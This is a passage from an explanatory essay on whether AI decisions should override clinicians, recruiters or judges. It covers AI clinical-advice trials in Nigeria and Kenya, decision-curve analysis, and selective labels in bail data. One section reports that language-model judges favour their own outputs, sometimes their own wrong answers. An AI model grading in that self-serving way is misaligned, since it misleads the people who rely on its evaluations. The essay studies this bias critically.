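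Neither plan took effect. A physician at the clinic independently examined the same patient and provided the treatment. The physician later rated the worker's two plans, which were unlabeled and in random order.

The health workers reported that the advice helped them provide better care in 95% of visits, and they changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. The physicians, however, saw little improvement. They found at least one error in 64% of the original plans, and that share fell by only about one percentage point after the advice, a change that could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a needed drug fell from about 38% to 36%, while tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful rose from 8 to 10 per 100 patients. There was also weak evidence that the most harmful plans became slightly rarer.

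The researchers then sent the notes on 59 patients to academic doctors, who had more training than the clinic physicians but had never met the patients. These reviewers judged that the advice had reduced the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points, from 63%. For the same patients, the clinic physicians saw a reduction of 4 points, from 93%, which again could be chance. The researchers had picked patients for whom the physicians saw serious harm or a large change between the two plans, so these percentages don't describe the clinics as a whole, but the two groups of doctors did reach different conclusions about the same plans.

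It isn't clear which group was right. Much of the gap seems to have come from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, for whom the AI had prompted more care. The academic doctors may have understood the long-term risks better. Or the physicians, who had talked to the patients, may have had good reason to doubt that the extra treatment would work or that it addressed the problem they came in for. A reviewer can't tell from the notes alone, because they include only what the health worker thought to ask and write down.

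Laboratory tests provided a check that did not depend on anyone's opinion of the plans, and the results were mixed. After the AI's advice, the workers avoided 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, but they also dropped one that would have been positive, because a worker misapplied the advice. They added 27 tests for anaemia, of which one was positive. That is under 4%, whereas the researchers had found anaemia in 11% of patients through broad screening, so the advice was not directing the extra tests to the right people. The physicians also did badly. They failed to order tests for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection, and anyone who used their plans as the answer key would have marked those omissions as correct.

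People can also use the same data to argue for or against AI override, depending on what they count. The model suggested nearly four changes per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used another language model to classify these changes and found that 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, while 35% would have moved it further away. By that count, adopting every suggestion would have improved the plans on balance. But most of the gain came from general advice to patients and from fuller records of their history and examination. Among suggestions about drugs and tests, slightly more would have moved the plan away from the physician's than towards it.

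### Better notes and uncertain benefits in Kenya

Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, has tested a similar tool in real patient care. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training instead of a medical degree. The tool, AI Consult, uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check the record as the officer writes it and shows a green, yellow or red signal. A red alert interrupts the officer, who has to acknowledge it but can keep the original decision.

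*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to officers with and without the AI tool. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its employees were authors. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without knowing which officers had the tool. Officers who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Two physicians who read the same notes often disagreed about whether they contained an error, but this disagreement would not by itself favour one group.

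Patients reported no clear benefit from the AI. About eight days after the visit, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be chance. Only about 39% of patients answered. Their reports are also an imperfect measure of care. Patients whose drugs the reviewers judged inappropriate were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. If Penda judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere, it would penalise careful prescribing.

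Penda's managers also made the AI's rating a target. They tracked how many visits ended with a red signal still showing, and told each officer with the tool how they ranked against their colleagues. This "left in red" rate fell from 35–40% to 20% among officers with the tool, but stayed at about 40% among those who could not see the alerts. The target was sensible in some respects, since the physicians found diagnostic errors in 46% of visits that ended with a red signal for diagnosis and in 21% of those that ended with a green one.

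Even so, the rate counts an officer who rightly rejects an alert the same as one who has missed something important. One officer complained of red signals for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep any medicine down. By Penda's measure, that officer would look worse with every such patient, and the easiest way to improve would be to comply with the alerts.

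In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then measured patient outcomes in a randomised trial that assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Reviewers again preferred the notes written with the AI, which had about 1.7 times the odds of a better rating for both the diagnosis and the treatment plan. But treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the AI (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%).

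The raw failure rate was slightly lower for the officers without AI, but patients in the two groups had visited a different mix of clinics and officers. After adjusting for that, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with the AI (odds ratio 0.77, 95% interval 0.55 to 1.08). The data are therefore compatible with a fairly large reduction in the odds, no effect, or a small increase. In absolute terms, the interval ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The trial was designed to detect a halving of the failure rate and was too small to detect an effect much smaller than that. A modest benefit is quite possible, and since the AI cost about four US cents per patient, even a small one could be well worth having.

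A panel of six Kenyan family physicians also reviewed 1,000 of the trial's visits with red alerts, and thought the AI's advice was definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers had followed the advice fully in 20% of the visits, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel judged 71.6% of the officers' responses not justified.

The 71.6% figure measures how the decisions looked on review, though anyone who wanted to give the AI the last word could quote it with some effect. The trial can't show how many patients would have done better if the alert had overruled the clinician. The whole AI group had only 102 treatment failures, so even if every one of them had followed a response that the panel faulted, about 600 of the 716 faulted responses would have had no treatment failure after them. The panel may still have been right about those cases, because many patients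 in primary care recover whatever the clinician does, and some mistakes, such as leaving high blood pressure untreated, cause harm only years later.

In a few cases, following the alert might have mattered a great deal. During the 2025 study, an infant with fever, vomiting and low oxygen died after a visit in which AI Consult issued red alerts recommending oxygen. Korom and colleagues considered the death potentially preventable, but could not establish whether the officer had seen the alerts.

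### When a language model is the judge

People judged most of the care in these studies, but physicians take a long time to review notes, and language models can review thousands of cases at little cost. Using a model as the judge creates a new problem when it is also one of the models being evaluated, or is closely related to one.

Employers already use language models to screen job applications, and applicants use them to write résumés. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had models choose between résumés written by people and the models' own versions. After controlling for the quality of the content, they measured a bias of 67% to 82% in favour of the models' own versions, depending on the model. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified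 applicants who wrote their own résumés. If the employer judged recruiters' choices by the model's ranking, a recruiter who picked an equally qualified applicant with a self-written résumé would appear to have made a mistake.

The research group Epoch AI found the same tendency in much newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), it gave six recent models tasks from its own research and graded the results by hand. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task, though two reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. The models also preferred their own output to human work that Epoch's staff judged better. The staff might prefer work done in their own way, but their opinion carries some weight because they had to use the results.

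Some of this preference may be deserved, since a model that writes better answers than its rivals should choose its own more often. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen et al., 2025) tested this on questions with checkable answers, including mathematics and programming. Stronger models did tend to prefer their own answers, and they were often right to. However, a model could still prefer its own wrong answer to a correct one.

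Part of the self-preference effect may also come from how researchers measure it. A model that gets a hard question wrong may not recognise the right answer, and might choose a wrong one no matter who wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by checking how often a judge also votes for wrong answers from other models. With this correction, only about half of the initial findings of self-preference remained statistically significant.

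That correction helps explain the bias, but it does little to help someone the model is judging. Whether the model favours its own answer because it recognises the style or because it can't detect the mistake, it will be least reliable when it is wrong and the person is right. Those are the cases where an answer key most needs to be accurate before anyone uses it to justify an override.

The medical studies suggest that the problem varies. At Penda, Korom and colleagues repeated the physicians' review with two other OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and o3. Treatment errors fell by 21.5% in GPT-4.1's ratings and 19.1% in o3's, compared with 12.7% in the physicians'. Korom and colleagues mention Goodhart's law as a possible reason, which is that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. The officers had been writing their notes while a language model monitored them. For diagnostic errors,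 though, o3's estimate was almost the same as the physicians', and both models agreed with individual physicians more often than the physicians agreed with one another.

In Nigeria, Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the potential harm in the two sets of plans. Its ratings showed much more harm in both sets than the clinic physicians' ratings had, but like theirs, showed only a small, statistically insignificant improvement after the AI's advice. On the size of that improvement, GPT-5's ratings were closer to those of the physicians who had examined the patients than to those of the academic doctors who had read the notes.

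## How does decision-curve analysis weigh one kind of error against another?

An accurate answer key shows which decisions were wrong, but not how much each mistake matters. Decision-curve analysis compares methods for making yes/no decisions, such as whether to treat a patient, when missing a case and acting needlessly do different amounts of harm. Vickers and Elkin (2006) introduced it in *Decision curve analysis* and applied it to models that predict how far a prostate cancer has spread. They start from the idea that the risk at which a patient would choose treatment shows how that patient weighs the two errors.

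### The threshold probability

Suppose a man might have an aggressive prostate cancer. A biopsy would find it, but biopsies are uncomfortable and can cause infection. He would want one if he certainly had the cancer and refuse it if he certainly did not. At some risk in between, having the biopsy and skipping it would be equally good for him. That risk is his *threshold probability*, the lowest risk at which he would want the biopsy.

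*A Comparison of Decision Curve Analysis with Traditional Decision Analysis* (2021) gives a value to each of the four possible outcomes. Having no cancer and no biopsy is worth 1, and having a needless biopsy is worth 0.95. Finding a cancer is worth 0.8, because treatment has lasting side effects, and missing one is worth 0.35. The harm of a needless biopsy, *H*, is therefore 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, and the benefit of a needed one, *B*, is 0.8 − 0.35 = 0.45.

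If the man's risk of cancer is *p*, a biopsy brings the benefit with probability *p* and the harm with probability 1 − *p*. It is worth having when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*H*. At the threshold the two are equal, which gives

*p*/(1 − *p*) = *H*/*B*, or *p* = *H*/(*H* + *B*).

Here the threshold is 0.05/0.50, or 10%. The odds at 10% are 1 to 9, so someone with this threshold thinks missing a cancer is nine times as bad as having a needless biopsy.

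Doctors can state a threshold without putting a number on every outcome, by saying how many biopsies they would do to find one cancer. *Net benefit approaches to the evaluation of prediction models* (Vickers, Van Calster and Steyerberg, 2016) describes a urologist who would do no more than ten, which is a threshold of 10%. The urologist reasons that some colleagues might biopsy at 6% or 7%, but that a threshold below 5% would make little sense, since about 4% of biopsies cause an infection and nearly every 70-year-old would qualify. Older men, or those who dislike medical procedures, might want a biopsy only if their risk of cancer were at least 15%, but few would refuse one at 20%. The reasonable range is therefore about 5% to 20%.

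A threshold depends on facts as well as values. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but causes an equally serious side effect in 1% of people. The benefit equals the harm for someone with a 10% risk of a heart attack, so 10% is the threshold. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. A patient who misjudges how well a drug works may therefore choose a threshold that doesn't fit their own values. A doctor can correct that mistake and still leave the choice to the patient.

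### Net benefit and the decision curve

Once someone has chosen a threshold *p*, the formula for *net benefit* puts both kinds of error on one scale:

Net benefit = TP/*n* − (FP/*n*) × *p*/(1 − *p*)

TP is the number of true positives (ill patients correctly identified), FP is the number of false positives, and *n* is the number of patients assessed. Multiplying by the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. At a 10% threshold, each false positive cancels out one ninth of a true positive. A net benefit of 0.07 is as good as finding seven ill patients in every 100 with no false positives. Missed cases have no separate term because the number of ill patients is fixed, so each miss already lowers TP by one.

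To draw a decision curve for a model that estimates risk, an analyst picks a threshold, counts everyone at or above it as positive, and calculates the net benefit. The analyst then repeats this for other thresholds in the reasonable range and plots net benefit against the threshold.

The graph also needs two lines for comparison. "Treat none" finds no ill patients and raises no false alarms, so its net benefit is always zero. The net benefit of "treat all" starts at the proportion of patients who are ill and falls as the threshold rises, reaching zero when the threshold equals that proportion. A model is worth using at a given threshold only if its net benefit is above both lines.

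### A clinician and an AI with different kinds of error

Suppose a clinician and an AI assess the same 1,000 patients, of whom 100 are ill.

| | Ill patients found | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 80 | 20 | 120 | 140 |
| AI | 70 | 30 | 50 | 80 |

At a 10% threshold, the clinician has a higher net benefit (0.080 − 0.120/9 = 0.0667) than the AI (0.070 − 0.050/9 = 0.0644), even though the AI makes 60 fewer errors and so should prevail by the argument from error. At 20%, where a false alarm counts a quarter as much as a case found, the AI has the higher net benefit, 0.0575 to the clinician's 0.0500.

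| Threshold | Clinician | AI | Treat all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0737 | 0.0674 | 0.0526 |
| 10% | 0.0667 | 0.0644 | 0.0000 |
| 12.5% | 0.0629 | 0.0629 | −0.0286 |
| 20% | 0.0500 | 0.0575 | −0.1250 |
| 50% | −0.0400 | 0.0200 | −0.8000 |

If the AI always overrode the clinician, there would be 70 fewer false alarms, but ten more ill people would go untreated. That is seven false alarms avoided for each ill person missed, so the AI's and the clinician's decisions are equally good at a treatment threshold of 12.5% (odds of 1 to 7). People with a lower threshold should prefer the clinician's decisions, and people with a higher one should prefer the AI's.

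Counting errors equally amounts to choosing a threshold of 50%, where the odds are 1 to 1. The AI's lead there is 0.06, which is its 60 fewer errors divided by 1,000 patients. Few people would want a threshold that high for a serious illness with a safe treatment. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (Feng, Hong and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example from more than a million pregnancy records in China. Doctors' judgments of which pregnancies were high-risk predicted birth defects with about 80% accuracy. Fewer than 5% of the births were abnormal, so a rule that declared every pregnancy low-risk would have been right at least 95% of the time without finding any cases.

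*Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (2026) explains the comparison with treating everyone or no one by relating the curves to the proportion of flagged patients who are really ill. Of the 200 patients the clinician flagged, 80 were ill, so following the clinician beats treating no one at any threshold below 40%. Of the 800 the clinician cleared, 20 were ill, so following the clinician beats treating everyone at any threshold above 2.5%.

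### Moving the AI's cut-off

One objection is that the AI's 70 cases and 50 false alarms depend on an adjustable cut-off. An AI that estimates risk might produce those figures by flagging everyone with a risk of 20% or more. It would then be unfair to use them to judge the AI for a patient whose threshold is 10%, since that patient would use a lower cut-off.

Suppose that with its cut-off lowered to 10%, the AI finds 12 more ill patients but raises 60 more false alarms. It now finds 82 cases with 110 false alarms, while the clinician finds 80 with 120. The AI is better on both counts, so nobody could prefer the clinician's decisions on the ground that one kind of error is worse. The AI's net benefit at the 10% threshold is 0.0698. If lowering the cut-off again to 5% gave 88 cases and 190 false alarms, the AI would also lead at that threshold, with a net benefit of 0.0780 to the clinician's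 0.0737.

An AI is better at every reasonable threshold if its net benefit is higher than the clinician's across the whole range, here 5% to 20%, with the cut-off set to match each threshold. It also has to beat treating everyone and treating no one. If it passes this test, a difference in values within that range no longer justifies following the clinician, and doing so would require another reason, such as private information about a particular patient.

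The reply applies to the clinician too. Someone who flags 200 patients because missing a case seems terrible might flag far fewer if patients asked for action only above a 20% risk. A fair test gives both sides the threshold to aim for and uses the settings that the hospital will use. If the software comes with a fixed cut-off of 20%, its excellent results at 10% don't help patients whom it overrides at 20%.

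### The prostate biopsy study

Researchers often summarise a model by its *discrimination*, meaning how well it ranks people by risk. The usual measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen person with the disease than to a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

Nam, Kattan and colleagues (2011), in *Prospective multi-institutional study evaluating the performance of prostate cancer risk calculators*, tested two calculators on 2,130 men who had biopsies at five centres, 867 of whom (40.7%) had cancer. Vickers, Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit*, use the results to show the limits of discrimination as a measure. The Sunnybrook calculator had an AUC of 0.67 and PCPT had 0.61, but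 neither had a higher net benefit than giving every man a biopsy unless the risk threshold for biopsy was above 30%. Few men would want to wait for a risk that high before having one.

At a 10% threshold, a calculator improves on giving everyone a biopsy only if it spares more than nine healthy men the procedure for every cancer it misses. That is difficult when four in ten of the men have cancer, and a calculator that ranks men moderately well by risk may fall short.

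A model can also rank people well and still predict the wrong risks. Vickers and colleagues point out in their 2019 guide that dividing every man's predicted risk by ten would leave the AUC unchanged. But a man with a 40% risk would then be told it was 4%, and might well refuse a biopsy. Predictions are *calibrated* if they match what happens, so that about 10% of the people given a 10% risk have the disease. The guide attributes the prostate result to the model underestimating risk.

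The result is evidence against these calculators, not against prediction models in general. In the data used for the 2021 comparison, a newer model had an AUC of 0.774, fairly good calibration, and a much higher net benefit than PCPT. Every man in the 2011 study had a biopsy, so the researchers knew what each calculator would have missed. They could not have known this for men who had no biopsy.

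### Recalibration and cost curves

In *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models*, Millard, Sperrin and colleagues (2025) describe a way to tell whether a model ranks people poorly or just needs recalibrating. At each threshold, an analyst tries every possible cut-off on the model's scores and records the highest net benefit. Joining these points gives an "upper envelope", the best curve the model could achieve if someone corrected its risk estimates without changing how it ranks patients. In a simulation where 20% of people were ill, recalibration would have substantially improved the net benefit at thresholds between 10% and 60%.

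This matters for a dispute between a clinician and an AI, because an AI that performs worse only because it is poorly calibrated may be easy to fix. But the upper envelope uses the cut-offs that worked best in the test data, so it probably overestimates how well the AI would do on new patients. A hospital should not treat the envelope as evidence of how the uncorrected software performs.

Millard and colleagues also connect decision curves with *cost curves*, which computer scientists use to show the harm from errors instead of the benefit from correct decisions. The closest relative is the Brier curve. If FN is the number of missed cases, its height is

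Loss = 2 × [(1 − *p*) × FN/*n* + *p* × FP/*n*].

In the clinician-and-AI example, the loss at a 10% threshold is 0.060 for the clinician and 0.064 for the AI. At 20%, it is 0.080 for the clinician and 0.068 for the AI. Lower loss is better, so the clinician does better at 10% and the AI at 20%, as with net benefit. Millard and colleagues prove that the two measures rank options the same way at any single threshold.

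Net benefit and the Brier curve's loss can disagree when each is averaged over several thresholds. Suppose 76% of patients have a threshold of 10% and the other 24% have a threshold of 20%, with the same pattern of illness and errors in both groups. If the AI and the clinician keep their original decisions, the average net benefit slightly favours the AI, while the average loss slightly favours the clinician. The two measures make different assumptions about why thresholds differ. Net benefit assumes that missing a case is equally bad for everyone and only the harm of a false alarm varies, whereas the Brier curve assumes that the two harms always add up to the same total.

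Often neither assumption is right. In prostate screening, an older man may have fewer years to gain from finding a cancer and a higher risk of complications. Millard and colleagues recommend working out how harmful each kind of error is for the particular decision before averaging.

The area under the Brier curve is the Brier score, a common overall measure of how accurate probability forecasts are. It covers every threshold from 0% to 100%, including many that no patient would choose. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, propose a version that covers only a plausible range. They also reviewed papers from major machine-learning conferences and found that most researchers used a single fixed threshold or looked only at the highest-scoring cases. From such a score, readers can't tell who would do better at a threshold the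 researchers didn't test.

### How much certainty an override needs

Net benefit is an estimate from a sample, and the differences are often small. In the example, the clinician's lead at the 10% threshold is 0.0022, equivalent to about two more cases found per 1,000 patients. Given the size of the example's sample, that lead could easily be due to chance.

Vickers and colleagues illustrate the problem in their 2023 paper with a hypothetical study of 600 men. At a 10% threshold, a well-calibrated model has a net benefit of 0.1674, compared with 0.1574 for giving everyone a biopsy. The difference is equivalent to about nine fewer biopsies per 100 men with no cancers missed, but its 95% confidence interval just includes zero. A study would need four or five times as many men to have a reasonable chance of ruling out zero. At a 7.5% threshold, it would need about 12,000 men.

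They nevertheless argue against waiting for statistical significance. Someone who has to catch one of two buses should take the one that seems more likely to arrive on time, even if the evidence is weak. Similarly, a doctor with a patient in the room must either order the biopsy or not, and should choose the option with the higher expected benefit. Uncertainty is a reason to do more research when better information would be worth its cost.

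The argument is convincing for the doctor treating the patient but weaker for a hospital deciding whether to let software overrule its doctors, because the hospital has more than two options. It can show the doctors the AI's estimates while it collects more data, which gives it much of the benefit and still lets the doctors catch the AI's mistakes. If the AI's lead is small and uncertain, that may well be the better choice.

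### When a different weighting looks like a mistake

Doctors with different thresholds can look less skilled than an AI even if they estimate risk equally well. Suppose two doctors rank patients exactly as well as the AI in the example. The first acts at a 10% risk and finds 82 cases with 110 false alarms per 1,000 patients. The second acts at a 20% risk and finds 70 cases with 50 false alarms. On average, they find 76 cases with 80 false alarms. With a cut-off of 15%, the AI might find 77 cases with the same 80 false alarms, and so appear slightly better than the doctors.

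Feng and colleagues show that this happens whenever equally skilled people use different cut-offs. A *ROC curve* plots the proportion of ill patients found against the proportion of healthy patients falsely flagged, for every possible cut-off. The best possible curve bends downwards, so the average of several points on the curve falls below it. The gap in the example is only one case per 1,000 patients, but it grows as the doctors' cut-offs move further apart.

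The same thing can happen to a single doctor. A doctor might biopsy a worried young father at a 6% risk of cancer but wait until 15% for an older man who dreads the procedure. Because these cut-offs differ, the doctor will seem to predict cancer less well than software that applies one cut-off to everyone, even though each decision may be right for the patient.

Oakden-Rayner and Palmer (2020), in *Docs are ROCs*, cite a review in which at least 70% of papers comparing people with medical AI used simple averages. They reanalysed several well-known studies by fitting a curve through the individual doctors' results. In one of these, on skin cancer, the average dermatologist had fallen below the AI's curve, but the area under the curve fitted to the 22 dermatologists was 0.97, compared with 0.94 for the AI.

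That doesn't prove that the dermatologists were better. Oakden-Rayner and Palmer read most of the doctors' results off published graphs, and a curve fitted through single decisions by many people is only an estimate of what any one of them could do at other cut-offs. In another study, on pneumonia in chest X-rays, the AI still had the higher figure, 0.77 against 0.73, but with only four radiologists the difference could have been due to chance. These systems are much older than the models of 2026, but the statistical problem would be the same with a newer AI, though a large enough lead would remain after the correction.

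### One threshold for everyone

A decision curve doesn't show which threshold is right. People first have to decide which thresholds are reasonable, based on the harms of the two errors, and only then check whether the model helps at those thresholds. In their 2019 guide, Vickers and colleagues describe researchers who reverse this order. They find that a model does best at thresholds between 30% and 40% and conclude that patients should have treatment if their risk is higher than that.

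If one option is best across the whole reasonable range of thresholds, a hospital can adopt it without asking about each patient's preferences. If the curves cross within that range, as they do in the clinician-and-AI example, no single choice suits everyone. A rule of always following the AI would then benefit patients with high thresholds but leave those with low ones worse off.

An average can hide such losses even when everyone has the same threshold. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Population-Level Decision Curve Analysis May Mislead the Evaluation of Prediction Model Usefulness*, imagine two groups of 100,000 people, half of whom are ill. On a 100-point quality-of-life scale, treating an ill person adds 60 points in the first group and 45 in the second. A needless treatment takes away 4 points in the first and 3 in the second. The benefit is 15 times the harm in both groups, so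 everyone has a threshold of 6.25%.

A model finds 90% of the ill people in the first group and 98% in the second, with false alarms for 2% of healthy people in each. Its overall net benefit is 0.4693, against 0.4667 for treating everyone, so the model seems better. But average quality of life is very slightly higher when everyone is treated, at 91.50 points against 91.49. The averages are close because the model's loss of about one point per person in the first group is offset by a similar gain in the second. Wang and colleagues suggest drawing a separate curve for each group and treating opposite results as a warning.

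Even a curve for the right group describes the effect of a policy on many people. Suppose a well-calibrated model gives a man a 12% risk of aggressive cancer, and his threshold for a biopsy is 15% because he hates invasive procedures. He has good reason to refuse one. Software that ordered a biopsy for everyone above 10% would overrule him even if he accepted the 12% estimate. Among 100 men who refused for the same reason at the same risk, about 12 would have the cancer. A reviewer could count those 12 refusals as errors, but all 100 men made the same choice on the same information, and the other 88 avoided a biopsy they didn't need.

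## What can be known about the choices that were not made?

To calculate net benefit, an analyst has to know how every case would have turned out. The prostate researchers knew because every man had a biopsy, but courts never learn what jailed defendants would have done if released. Data like the courts' have *selective labels*, meaning that the outcome is recorded only for cases that the decision-maker treated in a certain way.

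Lenders have the same problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that made small loans. If a loan officer had approved a loan that the AI would have refused, D'Amour could look up whether the borrower repaid, but if the officer had refused a loan that the AI would have approved, there was no repayment record to check. When the person and the AI disagree, records can therefore test the AI's decision only if it was the stricter one.

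### A judge and an algorithm

Suppose a judge sees 1,000 defendants and releases 700, of whom 105 fail to appear for trial. An algorithm would also release 700, including 600 of the people the judge released, and 60 of those 600 fail to appear.

| | Judge released | Judge jailed |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm would release | 600 (60 failed to appear) | 100 (unknown) |
| Algorithm would jail | 100 (45 failed to appear) | 200 (unknown) |

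The 200 defendants whom both the judge and the algorithm would jail add no missed court dates to either total. The totals can differ only because of the two groups of 100 on which the judge and the algorithm disagree. The 100 whom only the judge released missed 45 court dates. The 100 whom only the algorithm would release could have missed between none and 100. With the 60 dates missed by defendants whom both would release, the algorithm's total is between 60 and 160. The algorithm does better than the judge only if fewer than 45 of the 100 people it alone would release would have failed to appear.

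An analyst who ignored the missing outcomes would get a misleadingly clear answer. Among defendants with known outcomes, 10% of the algorithm's choices fail (60 of 600), compared with 15% of the judge's (105 of 700). The algorithm would look better on this measure even if all 100 defendants with unknown outcomes would have fled.

The example does avoid weighing one kind of error against another. Because both sides release 700 people, each missed court date the algorithm prevents also means one fewer person in jail who would have returned to court. If 20 of the 100 people whose outcomes are unknown would have failed to appear, the algorithm would make 25 fewer errors of each kind.

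### Filling the gap with similar defendants

The simplest remedy is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records. If 20% of those released defendants failed to appear, the analyst adds 20 failures to the 60 already known. The algorithm's total is then 80, 24% lower than the judge's 105. Other assumptions give very different results.

| Share of the unknown 100 who would have failed to appear | Algorithm's total | Compared with the judge's 105 |
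|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80 | 24% fewer |
| 30% | 90 | 14% fewer |
| 45% | 105 | No difference |
| 60% | 120 | 14% more |

Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used this method in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, the best-known comparison of judges with an algorithm. They estimated that ranking defendants by the algorithm's predictions could reduce crime by up to 24.7% with no change in the jailing rate, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. In the simulation, every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and racial disparities could fall too.

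Their 2017 working paper analyzes data on 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Judges released 73.6% of them, and 15.2% of those released failed to appear. "Crime" in the main New York results means failure to appear, since state law required judges to consider only that risk. The researchers trained the algorithm on one set of cases and used a separate set to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved, so that chance patterns in the first set would not make the algorithm look better than it was.

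The method's weak point is private information, which the judge has but the analyst lacks. The working paper gives the example of a judge who can see gang tattoos, knows that they predict trouble, and never releases a young defendant who has one. The tattoos are not in the data. So the young defendants with known outcomes all lack gang tattoos, and the analyst would wrongly assume that those in jail would fail at the same low rate.

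A moderate amount of this would not overturn the estimate. In the example of the 1,000 defendants, the judge does equally well only if 45% of the jailed group would have failed to appear, more than twice the rate of their look-alikes. A single judge's records can't establish whether judges know that much, but the records of several judges can help.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a method called *contraction*, which uses differences in leniency between judges. Suppose a lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants and 150 fail to appear. A strict judge sees 1,000 similar defendants, releases 800, and 120 fail to appear. The analyst starts with the lenient judge's 900 and has the algorithm jail the 100 with the highest predicted risk. If 50 of those 100 had failed to appear, the remaining 800 include 100 who failed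 to appear, compared with the strict judge's 120. The outcomes for all 900 are known because the lenient judge released them, so the analyst doesn't have to guess what the people jailed by the algorithm would have done.

The two judges must see similar defendants. In New York, which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working in that courthouse that day, and Kleinberg and colleagues found no sign that lenient judges got easier cases. The most lenient fifth of judges released 82.9% of defendants. The next fifth jailed 6.6 more defendants in every 100 and had 9.9% less crime. With the same increase in jailing, the algorithm could have cut crime by 20.1%. It could also have matched the judges' 9.9% reduction by jailing only 2.8 more defendants in every 100.

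The stricter judges did worse because the extra people they jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. They could have chosen all of these people from the riskiest 12% of defendants, but only a third came from that group.

Contraction, however, tests the algorithm together with the lenient judge. The 100 people whom the judge jailed stay in jail throughout, so the algorithm benefits from anything the judge noticed about them. A win for the algorithm is good evidence for letting it flag more people for detention, but much weaker evidence for letting it release people whom even lenient judges would hold.

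Kleinberg and colleagues considered whether the lenient judges were better at spotting danger. They used the lenient judges' cases to predict how often defendants released by stricter judges would fail to appear, and the predictions were about right. If the lenient judges had been unusually perceptive, the stricter judges' defendants should have done worse than predicted. This is reasonable evidence that lenient judges have no special skill, but the test would not detect knowledge that all the judges share, for example if every judge jails defendants with gang tattoos.

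### Assuming the worst

Data from more lenient judges can also narrow the range of 60 to 160 in the first example. Suppose a more lenient colleague sees another 1,000 similar defendants, and the algorithm would again release 700 of them. The colleague released 680 of those 700, and 76 of the 680 failed to appear. Only 20 outcomes are missing, so the algorithm's total must be between 76 and 96. Even 96 is below the first judge's 105, so the algorithm does better than the first judge, barring chance differences between the two groups of defendants.

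Kleinberg and colleagues did a similar calculation in their working paper. They assumed that everyone whom the most lenient judges jailed would have failed to appear, as if those judges had perfect private information. Under that assumption, the algorithm kept 58.3% of its reduction in crime and 44.2% of its reduction in jailing, which still amounts to about 14% less crime or 18.5% fewer people in jail.

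The advantage remains because much of it comes from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, and their outcomes are known. Judges released 48.5% of the riskiest 1% of defendants, and 56.3% of those they released failed to appear. The whole result is therefore hard to explain by judges' private information. The estimated advantage assumes that judges would always follow the algorithm, and the researchers stress that they are measuring the possible gain, not proposing that an algorithm make the decisions.

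Records from more than one judge can narrow the range further. Suppose a third judge sees similar defendants and releases only 650 of the algorithm's 700, but 610 of them appear for trial, compared with 604 of the lenient colleague's 680. At least 610 of any such 700 would therefore appear, so at most 90 would fail to appear. The lenient colleague's 76 failures set the minimum, so the range shrinks from 76–96 to 76–90.

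*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) proves that limits of this kind are the tightest possible without further assumptions. D'Amour points out that they are tighter than limits based only on the most lenient decision-maker. With one set of human decisions, the width of the range depends on how many people the AI would accept but the judge refused. An AI that nearly always agrees with the judge is therefore easy to evaluate, but it would rarely override the judge.

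### What an exact answer requires

Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, work out when an analyst can replace a range with a single figure. They study how far algorithms must trade accuracy against fairness between two groups, and don't compare judges with algorithms, but the missing outcomes cause the same difficulty. They get an exact answer under two conditions:

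- Among people with the same recorded attributes, those with known outcomes must be no different, on average, from those without.
- Every kind of person must have some chance of having their outcome recorded.

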